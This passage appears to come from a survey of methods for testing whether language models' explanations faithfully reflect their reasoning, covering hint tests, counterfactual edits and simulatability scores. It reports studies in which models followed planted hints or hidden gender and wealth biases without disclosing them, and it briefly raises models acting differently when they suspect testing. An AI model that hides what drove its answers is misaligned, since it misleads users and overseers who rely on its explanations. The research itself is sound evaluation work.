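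They do not conclude that large models can describe their own reasoning. On common-sense tasks, the reason people find convincing is probably also the one an accurate model uses, so a model could score well by imitating human explanations. A harder case is one where people would not accept the real reason.

### Planted hints

A hint about the right answer can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used prompts containing example questions whose correct option was always (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option this pattern favoured, and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Across a set of tasks with such biased prompts, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

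Neither model had the long training in reasoning that newer models receive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to difficult multiple-choice questions and examined the chains of thought of two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned using it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in a question, although its answer followed one.

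Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
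| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The models admitted using hints that broke a rule more often than hints that applied social pressure. Admission rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size.

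DeepSeek-R1 admitted 75 per cent of the hints, almost twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. This model now has three reported rates (39, 59 and 75 per cent), so rates from different studies should not be compared directly.

Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so users may never see an admission made in the chain of thought. A search for telltale words such as "professor" found them in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent.

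### Concepts already in the input

The factor people worry about is often already in the input, so nobody has to plant it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

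Their method automates this kind of comparison. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions that change or remove one concept and keep the rest. The target model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the difference between the answers to a new version and to the original, averaged over the new versions. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

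Σ *P*′(*y*) · log(*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*))

*P*(*y*) is the share of answer *y* for the original question and *P*′(*y*) its share for the new version. If the shares are the same, the divergence is 0. In the nurse example they go from 26 and 74 per cent to 70 and 30, so the swap has an effect of

0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

The implied effect of a concept is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. For gender, this share is 0. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal and implied effects of its concepts. Because most questions contain only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size.

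They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average scores, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

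The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had made them more cautious, probably because of safety training, and their explanations did not reveal this.

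GPT-3.5's explanations also left out an ordinary bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the rich man was the one asking for help, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent, but it never gave wealth as a reason. An employer would care far more about this bias than about a hidden safety measure, but a single score does not show which of the two an explanation left out.

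One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused to eat. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment most, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it. All its explanations cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. By incompleteness they mean that an explanation leaves something out but is accurate in what it includes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which measures both hint mentions and Matton and colleagues' score, also describes failing to mention a hint as incompleteness.

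Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced each chain that had failed with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the chains behind those answers had contributed to them.

They also measured a hint's direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought from the run without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint but inserted the chain of thought the model had written after seeing it. Even chains that never mentioned a professor's opinion made the professor's answer more probable. The hint had evidently changed the reasoning itself, so the model had not simply picked the hinted answer and justified it afterwards.

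This matters to someone studying how the model works, but much less to someone reading the explanation. A doctor who reads a medical argument for option B would want to know that the model had looked for arguments for B because a professor favoured it.

Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment is weaker. They sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 explanations. But if a model mentions the hint in one explanation out of eight, a set of 16 will include at least one mention 88 per cent of the time, while a user who reads only one explanation will miss the hint seven times out of eight. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more samples hardly helped the small models. The language model that judged whether an explanation mentioned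 the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Mentions that explain nothing

The opposite error is to give credit for a mention that does not explain the answer. If the model refuses the loan applicant after a tester inserts "temporary", the sentence "Her temporary job is irrelevant" passes the insertion test. A sentence claiming that the temporary job counted in her favour would also pass. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their word matching has this flaw and misses synonyms. They tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested this would introduce other errors.

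Two methods of judging Young's data gave very different results. The first accepted telltale words as admissions and sent only unclear cases to three judges. By that count, the models admitted 97 per cent of the professor hints that changed their answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 54 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 99 and 68 per cent across all hints. Anyone who reports such a rate should therefore publish the judge's instructions and have people check a sample of its decisions.

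Even a strict judge only establishes that the explanation presents the factor as a reason. The applicant cannot tell from "She has a temporary job" whether a two-year contract would have been enough. To find out whether an explanation conveys this, a tester has to check what readers would expect the model to do in other cases.

### Odd inputs

Random insertions often produce unnatural sentences. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the altered inputs were and kept the most natural 20 per cent. Many of these still read badly, so in 2025 they kept only the top 5 per cent. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write, for each input, 20 insertions that fit the sentence.

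A natural insertion can change a model's answer even when it seems irrelevant. In one inference pair, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B was almost certain that the answer was "neutral". When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 94 per cent and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A person wouldn't cite the building's colour as a reason either, but the model's explanation applied equally well before the insertion, when it answered "neutral", so it cannot be the whole reason for the change.

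Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that altered inputs can make a model refuse to answer, and that text written by another language model may contain patterns that the target model exploits. The second concern also applies to Matton and colleagues' method, because GPT-4o writes its altered inputs. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful explanations even in response to naturally worded questions, with models justifying biased answers or taking plainly illogical shortcuts.

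These tests can also overlook causes. If an applicant has both a recent bankruptcy and several overdue debts, and either would be enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so a real reason looks unimportant. Changing several concepts at once would reveal such cases, but Matton and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Hints that models ignore

A hint test can use only the cases where the hint changed the answer. In Young's study, moving the hinted option to position (A) changed only 186 of 5,976 answers, too few for Young to include in the comparison of hint types. Anthropic also wrote in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than its earlier models, which made the test less informative, and by that autumn it said it had no workable replacement.

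The test is still useful, however. In a later rerun on thirty models, including newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, every model followed some wrong hints. Harder questions make the test more effective, because a hint is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is uncertain.

Testing only wrong hints can overstate how often a model acknowledges the hints it uses. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Testers should include correct hints and report the results for them separately. They also need to allow for questions the model would have got right on a second attempt without a hint.

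### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model approves an applicant in 60 per cent of runs. Two runs on her unchanged application will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A tester who runs the model once before and once after inserting a word would often conclude that the word changed the answer when it didn't. This variation also limits how well anyone can predict the model's answers from an explanation.

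Siegel and colleagues reduce random variation in the answers by always taking the model's most probable output. Matton and colleagues compare 50 answers to each version of the input, which makes an effect like that of gender in the nurse example hard to attribute to chance. A tester with a smaller budget can at least run the original input several times and see how often the answer changes when the input doesn't.

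Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and repeating the test does not solve this problem. If any edit can change the answer, a change after inserting "temporary" may have little to do with the word's meaning. The tester can check this by also making edits that should not matter, such as deleting a comma or inserting "local", and subtracting their average effect from the effect of inserting "temporary". But if deleting the comma reverses a loan decision every time, the comma is part of the reason for the decision, and an explanation that cites only the applicant's job misleads the applicant.

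## Scoring a text explanation by the predictions it supports

Suppose a language model refuses a loan applicant and explains, "Her job is temporary, so her income is not secure." Someone who reads this will expect the model to approve her if her job becomes permanent, and to refuse a similar applicant on a three-month contract. If the model does neither, the explanation has misled the reader, although it would pass a test that only looks for the word "temporary". The prediction test measures how often such expectations are right. It has five steps:

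1. Give the target model an input, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose changed versions of the input, such as the same application with a permanent job.
3. Show a predictor (a person or another language model) the original input, the answer and the explanation, and ask how the target model will answer each changed input.
4. Run the target model on the changed inputs.
5. Compare its answers with the predictor's guesses.

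The score measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets a predictor guess the target model's answers to changed inputs. It can be computed without knowing the model's real reasons. Hase and Bansal's experiment with undergraduates used the same method to test explanations such as LIME scores instead of free text.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

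A simpler test skips the second step and has the predictor guess the answer being explained, but the explanation can give that answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored small language models this way in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* and had to correct for this problem. One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can tell the model's answer from this sentence without learning how the model chose it. The researchers estimated that explanations written by people also gave the answer away, about 85 per cent of the time on common-sense questions and about 97 per cent on inference pairs.

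Their correction uses a language model as the predictor, which guesses each answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the guess from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The effect of an explanation is 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. The leakage-adjusted score averages these effects within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

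LAS = ½ (average effect of non-leaking explanations + average effect of leaking explanations)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. For these, the predictor's accuracy rises from 70 to 95 per cent when it sees the explanation. For the other 100, it falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The overall gain is 21.5 points, but the adjusted score is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5.

On common-sense questions, human explanations had an adjusted score of 14.7, and the best model's explanations scored 10.3. Plain accuracy can be badly misleading. With another model's explanations, the predictor correctly guessed 93.7 per cent of that model's answers to inference pairs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't give the answer away tended to lead the predictor to the wrong one. Crowd workers' ratings had little to do with the adjusted score, and the best indicator of a high rating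 was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

The correction has weaknesses. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, the remaining 3 per cent determine half of the score. The sorting is also unreliable. When three of the researchers took the predictor's place for 600 examples, they could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the language model had classed as non-leaking. The effects they found for single examples correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29).

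Changing the input mostly prevents an explanation from giving away the answer. "Her job is temporary" may reveal the refusal, but the predictor still has to work out what the model would decide if her job were permanent. Changing the input also suits how people use explanations, since they don't want to read a new one for every case.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues were the first to apply this test to free-form text explanations. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on picking which of two replies to an online post people preferred. They gave each explanation to language models, which wrote up to ten related questions to test it.

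For StrategyQA, people made the predictions, and they disagreed about which other questions an explanation let them predict answers to. In one case, the model had explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some people thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought it did not, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

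To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues asked predictors to judge entailment rather than guess. Predictors decided whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to the new question. They had to follow the explanation wherever it applied and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. For example, "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so the test excludes that question.

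Write *C*\* for the set of changed inputs to which the explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x*′) for the predictor's guess about input *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) for the target model's actual answer. Precision is the share of correct guesses:

precision = (number of *x*′ in *C*\* with *h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)) / |*C*\*|

Generality measures how varied the inputs in *C*\* are:

generality = 1 − average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over all pairs in *C*\*

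Here α measures similarity, for example as the share of words that two questions have in common. Suppose a tester writes four changed loan applications, and the explanation implies an answer to three of them. If the model answers two of these as expected, the precision is 0.67. If the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the generality is 0.3.

Precision and generality both need to be measured because an explanation can be precise by covering very few cases. The explanation "I refuse bakery assistants on three-month contracts who owe 12,000" may never mislead anyone, but it helps predict the decision on hardly any other application. In the experiments, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated, so a good result on one was little evidence of a good result on the other.

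The table gives precision in per cent.

| Model | StrategyQA, chain of thought | StrategyQA, post-hoc | Preferred reply, chain of thought | Preferred reply, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4's explanations led people to make wrong predictions in 16 to 19 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better than post-hoc explanations, because the model writes them before it answers, but found no clear difference. On the task of choosing the preferred reply, GPT-4 made the predictions in place of people, because it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Human agreement on that task was low, so its higher figures are less reliable.

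To check that the test gives bad explanations lower scores, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. The check is crude because an explanation of the opposite answer is about as wrong as an explanation can be, but a test that failed it would be worthless. Precision had almost no correlation with how convincing readers found an explanation.

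### The gain from reading the explanation

A precision of 80 per cent does not show that the explanation did any good. A predictor who knows how lenders usually decide might guess 80 per cent of the answers without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore starts from the simulatability gain, which Hase and Bansal also used, and divides it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

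A value of 1 means the explanations made every guess correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative value means they misled the predictor on average. The table compares two sets of explanations, each tested with 100 guesses.

| Explanations | Correct without | Correct with | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80 | 86 | 6 | 6/20 = 30% |
| Second set | 60 | 72 | 12 | 12/40 = 30% |

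The first set has the higher final accuracy and the second has the larger raw gain, but each removes 30 per cent of the predictor's errors. A bank that wants to know how often its customers will be wrong about the model needs the final accuracies, 86 and 72. A researcher who compares explanations across easy and hard tasks needs the normalised gain, but it becomes erratic when predictors already do well. An improvement from 98 to 99 correct guesses out of 100 gives a gain of 50 per cent, and a drop from 98 to 96 gives −100 per cent. It is safest to publish accuracy both with and without the explanations, so that readers can calculate the other figures.

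### Changed inputs taken from real records

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also objects to the inputs that earlier tests used. In an example from Chen and colleagues' work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the pea's weight and the method of comparison, but the predictor also needs the weight that the target model would assign to a dollar bill. A wrong guess may be due more to that missing information than to the explanation.

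Tests that change one concept at a time, such as Matton and colleagues' test, avoid such leaps but can't show how concepts interact. They can also produce impossible cases. When the researchers applied that method to medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. On employment records, it produced an executive in the lowest salary band.

They therefore took their changed inputs from existing tables. They grouped numbers such as age into bands and turned each record into a short description. The changed version of a record is another record in the same table that differs from it in at most two features, such as a second heart patient in a different age band with a different kind of chest pain. Such a case is possible and close enough to the first that the explanation should still apply. Each table had to contain at least ten such neighbours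 for a record, with a mix of true outcomes.

Six of the seven datasets are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and staff turnover (the staff records are synthetic). The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. It has no table of features, so the researchers generated the scenarios and paired scenarios that had the same kinds of people in different numbers. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

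### Results for eighteen models

The researchers tested 18 models released in 2025. Five smaller or cheaper models served as predictors. Each predictor received the original case, the target model's answer and the changed case, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The table shows results for ten of the target models, averaged over the predictors. The last column gives the share of pairs for which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation.

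| Target model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Normalised gain (%) | All predictors wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
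| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, 36.5 per cent, although predictors guessed Gemini 3 Flash's answers more accurately. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Giving GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason made little difference.

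*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one of them, a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma. The label is a little too strong for the column as a whole, because the column covers every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, including any in which they would also have been wrong without it.

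In the income data, predictors were more likely to be wrong together when the changed case had a different education level or occupation, while a change of sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used relevant features than disclosing their use of sensitive ones, so the concealed bias that the dilemma suggests was not the usual pattern. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation, although its prediction changed when these did.

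The normalised gain also varied widely between datasets, from an average of 42.8 per cent on diabetes to 6.0 per cent on the dilemmas. All the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains on the dilemmas, with Gemma 3 12B at −30 per cent. The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model wrote the changed versions. The gain on these questions was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. A company that wants to use a model's explanations of moral or social judgements can't rely on a good average from medical and financial tables, and should run the test on cases like its own.

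A model's stated confidence was a better sign of how useful its explanation would be. When a model rated its confidence as high, its explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points on average, compared with 4.5 points when it rated its confidence as low. Yet the high-confidence answers were not correct more often.

### The ceiling set by random answers

The score is limited because a model's answers can vary between runs. If a model approves a certain application in 80 per cent of runs, a predictor who always guesses "approve" will still be wrong a fifth of the time. To measure this limit, the researchers had two models answer every changed question many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most frequent answer. Its normalised gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' actual gains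 were nearly equal, at 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of the possible gain. Random variation accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's, and better explanations could in principle remove the rest.

A perfectly faithful explanation would also show when the model might have answered differently, but the score doesn't measure this. In one dilemma, five people would die whichever way the car went, and GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary. That may well have been accurate, but a predictor who believes it can only guess what the model will choose.

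### Explanations borrowed from another model

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each of five families. Self-explanations did better than the replacements in every family, by between 1.7 points of normalised gain for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5.

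*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer lacks. Part of the advantage could come from the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer, but the Gemma models write none and their own explanations still did better.

The advantage of a model's own explanations is real but small. They achieved gains of 30 to 36 per cent, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for explanations borrowed from another model, so roughly nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. The other model was also explaining its own answer, not the target model's. Even with no ability to observe itself, a model that gives a lot of weight to age will probably both decide by age and write about age, so its explanation will predict its answers better than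 another model's would.

A different experiment found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models of similar size on identical records of how one of them behaves, then asked both whether particular edits to a prompt would change that model's behaviour. The model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did, and the result was the same when the two swapped roles. The models answered only yes or no, so the experiment does not show that their explanations would also lack privileged knowledge.

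### Answers in free text

All these scores depend on a short list of possible answers. When the target model answers in its own words, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct guess. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used short-answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The changed input was a second question about the same passage. They scored guesses by exact match and by F1, which gives credit for shared words. If the target model answers "in June 1890" and the predictor guesses "1890", the exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.5.

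They tested three open models on 1,204 pairs of questions, with GPT-5 mini as the predictor. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the rate of exact matches. The last three kinds come from a program that alters the passage to find the parts that most affect the answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
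| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential part, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Quoting one sentence from the passage helped predictors far more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did, and smoother wording made the evidence less useful. The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' chains of thought helped predictors less than the explanations the models gave to users, perhaps because the chains were about five times as long.

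The reading task may favour chains of thought because they can contain the answer to the second question. In an example that Hong and Roth present as a success, the changed question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage does not mention such an office, and the predictor correctly guesses that the model will give no answer. Changing the question did not prevent this form of leakage. Llama's chains of thought also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

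### Summaries and medical advice

Exact guesses are impossible for longer outputs. Someone who knows that a model puts the key event into its summaries still can't guess the wording of the next one. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore ask only whether the output contains what the explanation leads a reader to expect. A language model splits the explanation into units, such as "the key event" and "quotes". A changed article counts only if it contains something for every unit. Precision then becomes

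precision = (units that appear in the new output) / (units in the explanation)

If an explanation lists a decision, its causes, its outcome and some statistics, and the summary of a new article includes only the first three, the precision is 0.75. The definition of generality does not change.

Medical advice needs a variation of this method, because a patient's symptoms appear in the question and the recommendations in the answer. The language model sorts the units into symptoms, which determine whether a changed question counts, and recommendations, which determine the precision. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by student annotators.

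| Task | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, post-hoc | Generality, chain of thought | Generality, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Medical advice | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

In a larger automatic run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. When Limpijankit and colleagues also showed GPT-4 Turbo its earlier explanation while it answered the changed inputs, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores are low because the model does not keep to its explanations, not because the method is flawed.

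The method works less well on medicine than this suggests. The annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96 per cent of the explanations of summaries correctly, but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a suspected cause, as a symptom. Only 52 of the 90 changed medical questions contained every symptom they needed.

A model may also be right to change its advice when it gets new information. It might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and train less hard. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model should tell them to stop taking it. The original symptoms are all still present, so the explanation would score lower on the test, although a sensible reader would not expect the same advice.

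The high scores for summaries have the opposite weakness. The prompt told the models to describe their approach in general terms, and an explanation like "include the key event" fits almost any summary by any model. A precision of 0.89 does not show that predictors learned anything from the explanations without a comparison to predictors who have not read them. Chen and colleagues had suggested a design that would allow such a comparison. The predictor has to pick out the real output from among several fakes, and the tester can run this with and without the explanation.

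### Unusual behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of open-ended answers by asking about one behaviour at a time. A language model searched real conversations for surprising behaviour, edited the prompts to find the cause, and ran the target model repeatedly on each version. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one run. A reader given a good explanation would learn that the parameter names had misled Gemma, and could then predict how it would answer the renamed version.

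Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, to explain their behaviour. They gave the explanations to five predictor models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to judge whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. Edits with effects in between were excluded, which keeps random variation from deciding the result. The predictors did no better with the explanations than when they saw only the conversation.

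This does not contradict the gains on medical and financial tables, because the tasks are very different. A patient description lists about ten features, and the explanation only has to convey which of them mattered and how, whereas any phrase in a long conversation might matter. The investigator had also picked out behaviour that seemed strange, which a model is likely to explain with an ordinary but wrong reason. For example, the smaller Qwen model, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

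Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the target model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect. They regard the test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected that someone was testing it. A loan applicant faces a simpler version of the problem, since only the bank can run its model. The bank can check the predictions its explanation would lead her to make before sending it, but she would have to apply again to check them.

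## How the choice of test questions and predictor changes the score

Suppose a bank wants to test the explanation "Her job is temporary, so her income is not secure." If the bank changes only the purpose of the loan, the explanation doesn't help a predictor guess the new decision. If the bank makes the job permanent instead, the explanation helps, unless the predictor already expects lenders to prefer permanent jobs. The same explanation can therefore produce a large simulatability gain or none, depending on the test question and the predictor.

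### Seven ways to change a question

In January 2026, Hong and Roth measured how much the test questions affect the score. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues had used, and tested the same explanations with seven sets of changed questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, with instructions to produce related questions whose answers they could confidently guess. The other four sets follow fixed rules that Hong and Roth derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people expect in conversation, for example that a speaker will be truthful, relevant and informative enough.

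- A presupposition flip changes something the question takes for granted. The original question is "Did the king of France visit Berlin?", and the changed one asks whether a president would visit if France had one in place of a king.
- A lexical substitution replaces the key term with a related one. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- A scalar adjustment makes a word of degree or quantity stronger or weaker. "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
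- Contextualization adds a relevant fact. "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"

The table shows results for explanations by GPT-4. The second column gives the share of changed questions that the target model answered differently from the original. The next two give the gain in percentage points from reading GPT-4's chains of thought, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as predictors. The last two give the accuracy of 28 people, who saw both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

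| Changed questions | Answer changed (%) | Gain, GPT-3.5 | Gain, GPT-4.1 | People without (%) | People with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
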